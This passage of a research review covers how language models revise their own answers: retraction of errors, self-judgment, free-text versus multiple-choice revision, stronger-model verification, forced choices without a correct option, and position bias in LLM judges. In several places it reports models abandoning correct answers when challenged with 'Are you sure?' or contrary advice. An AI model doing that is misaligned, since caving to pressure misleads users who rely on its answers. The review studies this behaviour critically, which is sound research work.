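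The two versions also differ in more than apparent authorship, because a model has to respond to a user's message but can stop after an answer in its own reply. Tsui therefore limits his claim to the text's role in the conversation. That role seems to matter, since two small models corrected more errors in their own replies when he shifted their internal activations towards the state they had when the error was the user's.

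Moving a model's real mistake into the user's message helps much less. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer in the other cases.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that models should have been able to recognize. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked about her directly. The researchers collected such wrong answers from three small open models and let each model continue from its answer. The models took back at most about 26% of these wrong answers.

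The researchers then trained probes on other question sets to read from a model's activations whether it treated an answer as correct. The probes were better at predicting which answers the model would take back than which were actually wrong. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of their answers. Pushing the activations towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none. The 70% included correct answers, so the intervention made the models more likely to retract without making them better at finding errors.

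These results suggest that a model keeps a wrong answer because it treats the answer as correct at that moment, even if it can answer correctly in another context. Deference may still contribute. Gemma's confidence rose when it was shown its own answer, so a model's own text could influence the internal signal that Yang and Jia measured.

Deference explains the counterargument experiment less well. The first answer was also the model's own text and was still in the conversation, yet an anonymous argument overturned it 48.7% of the time on average, and attribution added only 7.1 points. A model that mainly deferred to its own text should have kept its answer. Perhaps these models rarely check an answer until something prompts them to, and then give too much weight to whatever raised the doubt. This would fit the effects of both "Wait" and opposing advice, but no experiment described here tests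 it directly.

### The same model as author and judge

If a model tends to approve of its own work, its approval is weak evidence that the work is right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with themselves when judging their own output. Each model had to produce something with a given property, such as an invalid example of a concept, and then judge in a separate prompt whether the result had that property. The study used 12 tests and 491 concepts, and scaled the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

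Agreement varied greatly by task. It averaged 0.89 when models judged their own valid examples, but was close to chance when they deliberately wrote incomplete reasons for a correct answer and then had to say whether the reasons were incomplete.

The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. The estimate implies that a model scoring 0.1 higher on self-agreement had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

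This pattern appeared only across different models. Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it (the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147, with *p* = 0.66), so users can't rely on self-agreement to find the topics a particular model is likely to get wrong. The comparison between models is also fragile, since it rests on ten models and weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasons.

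Response bias could also have affected the scores. In 10 of the 12 tests, answering "yes" counted as agreement, so a model that always answered "yes" would appear highly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from real agreement. The result is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as a check on that answer, though it doesn't show that self-agreement causes mistakes.

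### Fixed options under a contrary argument

The advice and counterargument experiments both had models choose from a fixed list before and after the challenge. In the advice experiment, GPT-4o had only two options and could see its first answer, but it still changed that answer 83.8% of the time when the advice opposed it. Fixed options alone therefore don't protect a correct answer from a contrary argument. Neither experiment included an open-ended version, so they can't show whether a list makes such changes more or less common.

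## Revising in free text compared with revising among fixed options

A fixed list of options could protect correct answers during reconsideration, because the model can't switch to an answer outside the list. It could also make the model stick with a wrong option. To measure either effect, researchers have to ask the same questions in both formats. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, where six models revised each answer five times.

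### The same questions in both formats

DisambiguationQA tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In one item, an engineer meets a client "to discuss his payment policy" and tells "him" that "he" must pay on time in future. The model has to say whose policy it is and who should pay, either by picking one of four readings in the multiple-choice format or by writing its own in the free-text format. TinyTruthfulQA is a small sample of TruthfulQA. One of its questions is which church all Mexicans belong to. The published accuracies are multiples of 1/120 for DisambiguationQA and 1/95 for TinyTruthfulQA, which implies that the sets have 120 and 95 questions.

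Rahmani and colleagues tested SmolLM2 1.7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using three prompting methods. One asked for the answer directly, and another told the model to think step by step. The third, labelled SC, is less clear because the paper calls it self-consistency in one place and self-correction in another, and prints no separate prompt for it.

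In each later round, the prompt repeated the question with the instruction to "review your previous responses", which were still in the conversation. The model received no new evidence, so the free-text version counts as free reflection. The multiple-choice version is close to a forced choice, though the prompt didn't forbid other replies.

### Five rounds of revision

Rahmani and colleagues report that models choosing among fixed options rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but also rarely corrected a wrong answer. In free text, the models changed their answers more often. Many early changes corrected errors, but harmful changes became more common in later rounds.

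The paper shows the numbers of harmful and corrective changes only in charts, but lists accuracy after every round. This table averages those accuracies over all 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

| Round | DisambiguationQA, free text | DisambiguationQA, fixed options | TinyTruthfulQA, free text | TinyTruthfulQA, fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 21.5% | 36.3% | 73.5% | 57.0% |
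| Revision 1 | 22.5% | 35.7% | 71.3% | 59.5% |
| Revision 2 | 22.5% | 36.9% | 71.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision 3 | 23.3% | 35.2% | 70.8% | 60.7% |
| Revision 4 | 22.5% | 35.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Revision 5 | 22.5% | 36.1% | 71.7% | 61.1% |

Models scored higher with fixed options on DisambiguationQA and higher in free text on TinyTruthfulQA, and most average scores hardly changed after the first revision. The paper's text says the largest models scored below 20% in free text on DisambiguationQA, but its table lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 14B at between 33% and 41%.

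The averages also don't show the rapid early gains in free text that the researchers describe. On TinyTruthfulQA, free-text accuracy fell by about two points at the first revision and never recovered. After five revisions, only 5 of the 18 free-text runs were more accurate than at the start, compared with 15 of the 18 multiple-choice runs. The researchers may have based their description on a chart of "cumulative accuracy", a term the paper doesn't define.

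Single runs can differ greatly from the general pattern of stable choices among fixed options and early gains in free text. When Llama 3.1 8B thought step by step on TinyTruthfulQA with fixed options, its correct answers rose from 51 to 64 at the first revision, so it must have corrected at least 13 of its 44 errors. Two rounds later, it had only 53 correct. In free text, the same model with the same method fell from 64 correct answers to 53 and then returned to 64. Some of this movement is probably noise, because with 95 questions each answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

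Differences in starting accuracy also complicate the comparison. Suppose that in both formats the models changed 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 20% of their wrong ones. On TinyTruthfulQA, accuracy would rise from 57.0% to 59.9% with fixed options and fall from 73.5% to 71.5% in free text. The resulting accuracies are close to the real ones after one revision, so the opposite results needn't mean that models revise differently in the two formats. The charts of individual changes are evidence of a difference, because they show more changes in both directions in free text.

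### Semantic drift and logit inertia

Rahmani and colleagues attribute the later harmful changes in free text to semantic drift, in which successive revisions move away from the question or add invented facts. They attribute the uncorrected errors in multiple choice to what they call logit inertia. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible answer before converting the scores into probabilities. If a wrong option starts with a much higher logit than the right one, the model's new reasoning may be too weak to reverse their order.

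The results are consistent with both explanations but don't test either one. The researchers took each choice from the model's written reply and report no option scores, so they can't show that wrong answers persisted because they started with a large lead. They also don't report how far the free-text answers strayed from the questions. A test of inertia would track each option's probability from round to round and check whether the wrong answers that persist are the ones that started with the largest lead.

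Inconsistent grading of similar answers could also explain some of the apparent extra changes in free text. A model can reword its answer slightly and get a different grade, whereas in multiple choice many lines of reasoning end in the same letter.

A small set of possible answers does not always produce inertia. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reversed most of its correct yes/no answers when asked "Are you sure?" Rahmani and colleagues used a milder request to review previous responses, which may explain much of the stability they found. Seeing an earlier answer can also make a model keep it, as with Gemma 3 12B. But Rahmani and colleagues' models saw their earlier answers in both formats, so this alone can't explain why they changed their answers more in free text.

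Llama's answers to the question about Mexicans are an example of inertia followed by correction. In free text, the model first named the Roman Catholic Church, then withdrew the claim at the first revision. With fixed options, it switched from one wrong answer to another at the first revision, kept the second answer for three more rounds, and chose the correct answer at the fifth revision.

### Grading, guessing and conflicting answer keys

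The researchers graded the two formats differently. In multiple choice, they compared the model's letter with the answer key. In free text, GPT-4o graded DisambiguationQA and had to reject any answer that wasn't completely correct, which is a strict standard for an explanation of several pronouns. A model trained to judge truthfulness graded the free-text answers to TinyTruthfulQA. It may accept a cautious reply such as "None", while a multiple-choice question requires one particular option. These standards would favor fixed options on DisambiguationQA and free text on TinyTruthfulQA, which matches the results.

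Guessing also helps more when there is a list. A model that picks at random among four readings scores 25%, while a random free-text answer is almost always wrong. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its multiple-choice accuracy is:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

The average first-round accuracy of 36.3% on DisambiguationQA then corresponds to a *k* of 15%, which is below the 21.5% that the models scored in free text. The correction is rough because a model can choose wrong options more often than random guessing would. Still, the higher accuracy with fixed options on DisambiguationQA could come entirely from guessing. SmolLM2, for example, scored between 18% and 31% with options and between 4% and 8% without them.

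The answer keys can also conflict. In the free-text key for the engineer and the client, the policy is the client's and the client should pay, but the multiple-choice key gives option A, in which the policy is the engineer's and the engineer should pay. Llama chose option D in all five revisions and described it as the reading in which the policy is the client's, which the free-text key accepts and the multiple-choice key marks wrong. In this case, the apparent inertia is Llama keeping an answer that the other key accepts. The paper prints only one DisambiguationQA example, so it's unclear how common such conflicts are.

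Small models can also lose marks by failing to produce an answer in the required form. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) had small models write several candidate answers to each question and selected one by a fixed procedure. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, was only 5.6%. It rose to 19.2% when the researchers completed unfinished answers, put them into the required form and removed stray text, without changing the selection procedure. A small model's low multiple-choice score may therefore partly reflect badly formatted answers, which could be why SmolLM2 scored only 14% to 22% on TinyTruthfulQA with options but 42% to 62% in free text.

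The six models are now old, and five have at most 14 billion parameters. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may revise differently.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would not fully show how models revise their answers on contradictory pairs, because its questions have four options. A model that abandons one wrong option may choose another. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, then switches a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones to other options at random. It loses 5 correct answers whether the questions have two options or four. It also corrects 5 errors with two options, but fewer than 2 on average with four. Wrong choices may therefore seem harder to correct on four-option questions than they would be on pairs.

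Neither DisambiguationQA nor TinyTruthfulQA can reveal incoherent pairs. No study appears to have asked models to reconsider contradictory pairs both in free text and among fixed options. Rahmani and colleagues' comparison is the closest, but it supports only a prediction about pairs.

### New attempts and real corrections

If free text does produce more corrections, the model may have found its mistake, or it may just have made another attempt that happened to succeed. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, examined this in eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents,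 but it costs 5.

Copies of existing test questions didn't count. Three language models judged each new question and rejected it if any of them found a fault. The model under test was then told which questions had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

When the models had to invent questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17.2% to 28.1%. Because they replaced only the failed questions, a second attempt with the same 17.2% chance of success would have raised the share to about 31%, so the gain doesn't require any ability to learn from mistakes. When the models could adapt existing trick questions from outside the test, the share rose from 29% to about 60%. A second attempt at the original success rate would have raised it to only about 49%, so reflection may have helped here.

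For 97 (81%) of the 120 failed questions that the researchers could classify, the new attempt had the same kind of fault, such as copying a known question. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from chance. The judges agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The experiment also had the models revise only answers that the judges had already rejected, so revision could not lower their scores as it can in free reflection.

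### Choosing among one's own answers

Rahmani and colleagues suggest having a model explore answers in free text and then check them within a fixed set of options. This works only if the set includes the right answer and the model can recognize it.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, the right one is often missing from its other answers too. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered each of 150 questions 16 times. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the others only 43% of the time, so even choosing perfectly among the 16 answers would have left most of the errors uncorrected. A choice between a claim and its negation avoids this problem because one of the two options must be right.

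Models can have trouble recognizing the right answer, even among answers they produced themselves. In an early test reported in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models produce several answers to a question and then choose the best. The model's choice was significantly better than a random pick from the same answers in only 2 of 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as would occur by chance. Compared with random picks, GPT-4 Turbo's choices raised its score from 93.6% to 94.3% on grade-school math, while Llama 2 7B's lowered its score from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia.

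In this comparison, choosing can help little when the candidates are alike, and not at all when they are identical. But the models did much better when the researchers replaced the wrong candidates with obviously wrong ones, such as the answer to a different question. So the models could choose from a list, but they had trouble telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one that they had written themselves.

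Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion about toxic language. They had Mistral 7B revise its continuations of a text over several rounds, then showed it two of its own versions and asked which was less toxic. The revisions reduced toxicity, but with four of the six revision methods, the model had a lower success rate at identifying the less toxic version than at making its text less toxic.

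This test is weak evidence because the researchers used only one small model and drew the two versions at random, so some pairs may have been about equally toxic. Still, the result illustrates that a model can improve its output by following an instruction even if it can't reliably tell which version is better.

A later paper, *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of choosing among answers from the effect of the chooser's ability. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters solved each math problem four times. When their answers disagreed, either the same model or gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, had to choose among them. The table shows how many wrong majority answers each method corrected and how many correct ones it replaced with wrong ones.

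| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model picks the answer most consistent with the rest | 19 fixed, 9 spoiled | 34 fixed, 30 spoiled | 32 fixed, 47 spoiled |
| Same model fills in a checklist for each answer | 18 fixed, 57 spoiled | 28 fixed, 50 spoiled | 33 fixed, 50 spoiled |
| gpt-oss-120b fills in the same checklist | 61 fixed, 2 spoiled | 59 fixed, 1 spoiled | 28 fixed, 1 spoiled |
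| gpt-oss-120b reasons freely, then picks | 67 fixed, 1 spoiled | 99 fixed, 5 spoiled | 98 fixed, 0 spoiled |

With the checklist, the models that judged their own answers changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong to right on all three tests, while gpt-oss-120b almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The small models often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each mowing after the first four, and one of them quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

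Agrawal and colleagues explain the result by comparing the value of a verdict with the value of the vote. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct given its number of votes. In their development data, *p* was 77.8% for an answer with three of the four votes and 9.7% for an answer with one. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are about 3.5 and 0.11. To justify replacing the three-vote answer with the one-vote answer, a checker's approval has to outweigh the ratio of these odds:

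P(approves | answer correct) / P(approves | answer wrong) > 32.4

When the small models checked their own answers, they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one on GSM8K, and 1.3 times as likely on MATH-500. Any ratio above 1 is enough to break a two-two tie, but these ratios are too low to justify overturning a majority. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH-500. If the same holds for contradictory claims, a model's self-check might help a little when its repeated answers split evenly between the two claims, and do harm when it overrides a clear preference.

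The results also suggest that a model can choose from a fixed list of answers without following a fixed reasoning procedure. The checklist made gpt-oss-120b quote each fact that a solution relied on and say whether the solution used it correctly. When the model could reason freely before picking, its accuracy was higher than with the checklist by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MATH-500 and 9.2 on JEEBench. The checklist mostly made the model too cautious. On JEEBench, the hardest test, it approved only 25% of the correct answers. Even when reasoning freely, the model could reject every candidate and leave the majority answer in place, so this was not a strict forced choice.

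Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems itself. If it does better than every method in the table, there is little practical reason to have it choose among a weaker model's answers. They also can't say whether gpt-oss-120b's size, training or independence from the small models mattered most.

### Making the case for every option first

A model might judge its answer better if it first considered the alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, began with pairs of texts that resemble contradictory pairs. One text was a review, for instance, and the other was the same review with a few words changed so that the opposite sentiment was correct. A model that calls both reviews positive must be wrong about one of them. Li and colleagues therefore lowered its confidence when the two answers matched. If *c* is its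 confidence in its answer to the first review and *c*′ its confidence in the same answer to the second, then:

new confidence = ½[*c* + (1 − *c*′)]

If a model is 90% sure that the first review is positive and 80% sure that the second one is too, the adjustment lowers its confidence in its first answer to 55%. Adjusted confidence was better at indicating which answers were correct, but the method required people to write the edited texts.

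To avoid that, the researchers had the model write a justification for every possible answer, then showed it all the justifications and asked for its best guesses with a probability for each. They compared this with asking for guesses and probabilities without justifications. With GPT-3.5, adding the justifications raised the AUROC, the measure of self-knowledge that Hu used, from 0.694 to 0.835 on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, and from 0.768 to 0.834 on PIQA, which has two.

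The gain seems to depend on arguing for each option. When Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary reasoning attempts, the AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.787. The method didn't always score best. With another model, GLM-4, it reached 0.725 on CommonsenseQA, while measuring how often repeated attempts agreed reached 0.831.

Hu's argument implies that a model with better self-knowledge should be better at revising its answers. But Li and colleagues studied only the confidence score and left it to later research to use that score to correct answers.

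## What a forced choice can hide

When a model has to pick A or B, its answer doesn't show how sure it was, or whether it would have given that answer without seeing the options. A model can make the same choice every time for reasons that have little to do with which claim is true.

### Lists without a right answer

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with two options, both wrong. The questions included sums, MMLU items and medical exam questions. For "What is 0 + 0?", the options were 1 and 4. The prompt included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B", so a model could pass only by disobeying it and either saying that neither option was right or giving the correct answer.

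The researchers used three versions of the prompt. The plain version had no extra instructions. Another warned that "The answer may not be in the options", and the strictest told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong. The first three columns of figures show how often some of the models rejected both wrong options for a sum. The last column shows their accuracy when one option was right.

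| Model | Plain prompt | With the warning | Told to pick regardless | Accuracy with a right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.5% | 100% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 37% | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.5% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 100% |

GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was on the list, and almost never pointed out when it was missing. It presumably chose 1 as the answer to 0 + 0 because it was following the instruction to pick from the list, so its choice is no evidence of what it treats as true. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku also picked words such as "chair" and "apple" as answers to sums.

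The warning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet reject nearly every false sum, but it had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini objected less often with it. Even with the warning, the prompt still required A or B and didn't mention that the models could decline. An explicit option such as "none of the above" might have worked better, but the researchers deliberately left it out.

The exact rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.1 405B objected more often when told to pick an option regardless than when told nothing. On one set of sums, it rejected both options 42.5% of the time with the original instruction and an average of 80.2% of the time across six similar instructions.

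Training also affects how often a model rejects both options. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5 7B did so 40.9% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions, and never afterwards. DeepSeekMath 7B's rate fell from 92% to 12% after the same kind of training, then rose to 100% after further training on preferences. A model can therefore learn to answer questions without accepting every list of options it is given. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may reject both options more often.

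One of two contradictory claims is always right, but two contrary claims can both be wrong, as are the claims that Australia's capital is Sydney and that it is Melbourne.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, treat questions without a right answer as a writing error that educators already know how to prevent. They recommend the written checklists that exam authors use, and suggest that models could help flag bad questions. They also propose negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers and lets the model abstain.

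Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *λ* points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ* is above zero, which means:

*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

With two options, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a model no reason to abstain, because its preferred option is at least 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points gives it reason to abstain when that likelihood is below 75%. The penalty works only if the model can estimate its own chances of being right, and allowing abstention removes the guarantee that every pair gets a coherent answer.

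### Finding the answer by elimination

Even when the right answer is on the list, a model may find it by ruling out the others. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on three short handwritten texts about happiness, by a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. In the matching task, the model saw all three texts and assigned each one of three labels with an age and a gender. In the open-ended task, it estimated the ages without labels. Lee accepted an estimate for the youngest writer if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

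| Model | Matched the 17-year-old's text correctly | Gave an acceptable age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 (92%) | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 17 (71%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 0% |

Lee concludes that Claude Fable 5's success at matching came partly from ruling out the other two labels. The two results are compatible. A model that estimates the writer's age at about 22 will fail the open-ended task but can still match correctly, because 17 is the closest of the three labels. The labels also show that one of the writers is a teenager, which the model might not otherwise have considered.

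The study uses only three texts on one topic, so it can't show how often lists have this effect. Lee also chose the texts because they defy stereotypes, with the youngest writer sounding the most formal. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its figures as general rates.

When two claims contradict each other, a model can soundly choose one by eliminating the other. If it has good reason to reject "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", it has equally good reason to accept "Canberra is the capital of Australia". But a model that chooses the right claim from two might not have produced it without being shown it. Balepur and colleagues regard recognizing and producing an answer as separate skills. They accept multiple choice as a test of recognition, which is useful when a model has to compare answers, but estimate that only about 7% of users' requests to ChatGPT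 involve such comparisons.

To test the second skill, they suggest removing the options and asking for a short answer. Another of their fixes keeps the options but also asks for a justification. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel", which alone would suggest that it didn't know, but its justification calls them forms of energy.

A third suggestion is to ask for a probability for each option. When Lee did this, the label Claude Fable 5 rated most likely was right 99% of the time, but the model gave the true label an average probability of only 59%, an uncertainty that a forced choice would have hidden.

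### The odd one out

A model may also be able to eliminate options without knowing anything about the subject. The usual multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, some of which paraphrase each other. Since only one answer can be correct, a model can do better than chance by avoiding options that resemble each other.

To prevent this, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version with two options, one correct and one incorrect. For each question, they picked an incorrect answer that expresses the misconception the question is meant to test, and kept the two options similar in length and format where they could.

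Models' scores on the old version and the new two-option version were closely correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. Evans and colleagues argue that capable models would have done better on the old version if the extra options had helped them. They conclude that models were mostly not exploiting the flaw, so past results are probably valid.

The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 76% with five options and 85% with two. If spotting the odd one out doubled its success on the questions it didn't know, it would still score only 82% with five options. The close correlation is more reassuring, although it would also appear if all the models gained about equally from spotting the odd one out.

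A model can still use shortcuts when it has only two options, since the right answer may differ in style from the wrong one. Balepur and colleagues recommend contrast sets, which are pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. In one pair, the questions are what some aerosols block to lower temperatures and what increases moisture, and the options for both are "the sun" and "rain". A model that uses only the options will get one of the questions wrong.

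### Order and letters

Position bias, a preference for an option because of its letter or place in the list, affects even well-written questions. The usual check is to ask again with the options reversed. If the model picks the same text both times, the order didn't change its choice. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen each text once. If the two texts contradict each other, one of those replies is fully right and the other is a full reversal. A forced choice therefore prevents the model from contradicting itself within one reply, but it can still do so across two replies.

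The result also depends on what is swapped. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of swap on moral questions. The table applies them to a list that originally reads "A. Canberra is the capital" and "B. Canberra is not the capital".

| What changes places | New list | Model that always picks the first option | Model that always picks A |
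|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | A. is not, B. is | changes its answer | changes its answer |
| The letters | B. is, A. is not | keeps its answer | changes its answer |
| Whole lines | B. is not, A. is | changes its answer | keeps its answer |

Of the possible swaps, only exchanging the answer texts while leaving the letters in order exposes both letter bias and position bias. Llama 2 13B tended to pick B, and its consistency scores on difficult moral dilemmas differed by almost 80 points depending on whether the researchers swapped just the letters or the whole lines.

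More recent measurements come mostly from models that judge which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four such judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with the summaries adjusted to similar lengths. The table shows how often a judge's verdict changed when the two summaries swapped places.

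| Judge | Article before the summaries | Article after the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. A model may therefore have no fixed preference for the first or last option, and a correction that works for one prompt could make the results of another worse.

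Other recent tests show that order bias varies widely between models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no detectable order preference in either condition. Most of the others favored the second version. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of order bias in 908 comparisons of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such comparisons and only a slight bias overall. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

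A swap test, which repeats a comparison with the options in reverse order, can filter out many wrong choices. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages that differed in how relevant they were to a search query. On one test set, a Gemma model picked the better passage in both orders for 50.4% of pairs and the worse one in both orders for 5.9%. For the other 43.7%, its two verdicts disagreed. If one verdict was right and the other wrong in each of those pairs, a single comparison would be right about 72% of the time. Keeping only the stable picks raises accuracy to 89% but leaves almost half the pairs undecided. It also keeps the wrong picks in the 5.9%, because they are just as consistent as the correct ones.

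### Whether unstable choices matter

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that comparisons can be useful even though the order of the texts affects some verdicts. They had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. The verdicts changed mostly when human ratings of the two texts were close. For school texts, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings and 96% in the quarter with ratings furthest apart.

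A change of verdict between two nearly equal texts does little harm to an overall ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy well, while overall consistency predicted it much less well.

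This defence doesn't apply to contradictory pairs, because a claim and its negation can't be almost equally true in the way that two essays can be almost equally good. If a model changes its verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Brocai and Becker say their argument matters less for tasks with objective answers and clearly separated options. Their finding may still help predict where the errors occur, since the order of the claims probably sways a model more when it is nearly undecided.

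Letting the judge declare a tie didn't reliably help in the study of news summaries. With that option, Zarei and colleagues found more disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight cases, partly because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but offering the option still raised its disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8% when the article came first.

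The judges did better when they compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as fluency, and wrote an analysis before choosing. With a tie allowed, their verdicts in the two orders disagreed in 11% to 36% of cases. But 51% to 67% of the results were ties in both orders, and the same summary won both times in only 9% to 29%, so much of the improvement came from the judges not choosing. With two contradictory claims, a tie would mean that the model had declined to answer.

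### Whether separate ratings are more stable

Instead of choosing between two answers, a model can rate each on its own. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether this makes judgments more stable. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its content, and had the models judge again. The preference changed in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

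Direct comparisons also led models to report differences that did not exist. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs.

Separate scores could be stable because they don't distinguish much between answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that these scores cluster near the top of the scale, with some judges giving an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. But this doesn't fully explain Tripathi and colleagues' result, because separate scores still identified the better answer reliably when the other answer broke an instruction but sounded assertive, while direct comparisons became much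 less accurate. The instructions were formatting rules that a model can check one answer at a time, which favors separate scoring.

A rating scale is also a list of options, so it can have a position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this bias by varying the order in which the prompt lists the scores, and compares a fixed order with balanced sets of orders.

### Choosing one option and valuing the other

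A model's choice can also conflict with its own ratings. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.3% of the pairs that Llama 3.1 70B judged. This figure includes pairs in which the model picked a winner but gave both answers the same score.

Coarse scales cause part of the problem. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 out of 5 and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives another answer chances of 90% and 10%. Both get a 4 if the model reports its most likely score, but their averages are 4.4 and 4.1. Using such averages on a finer scale reduced conflicts to 14.9%. Where this removed a conflict, the forced choice may have revealed a real preference that the original rating had hidden.

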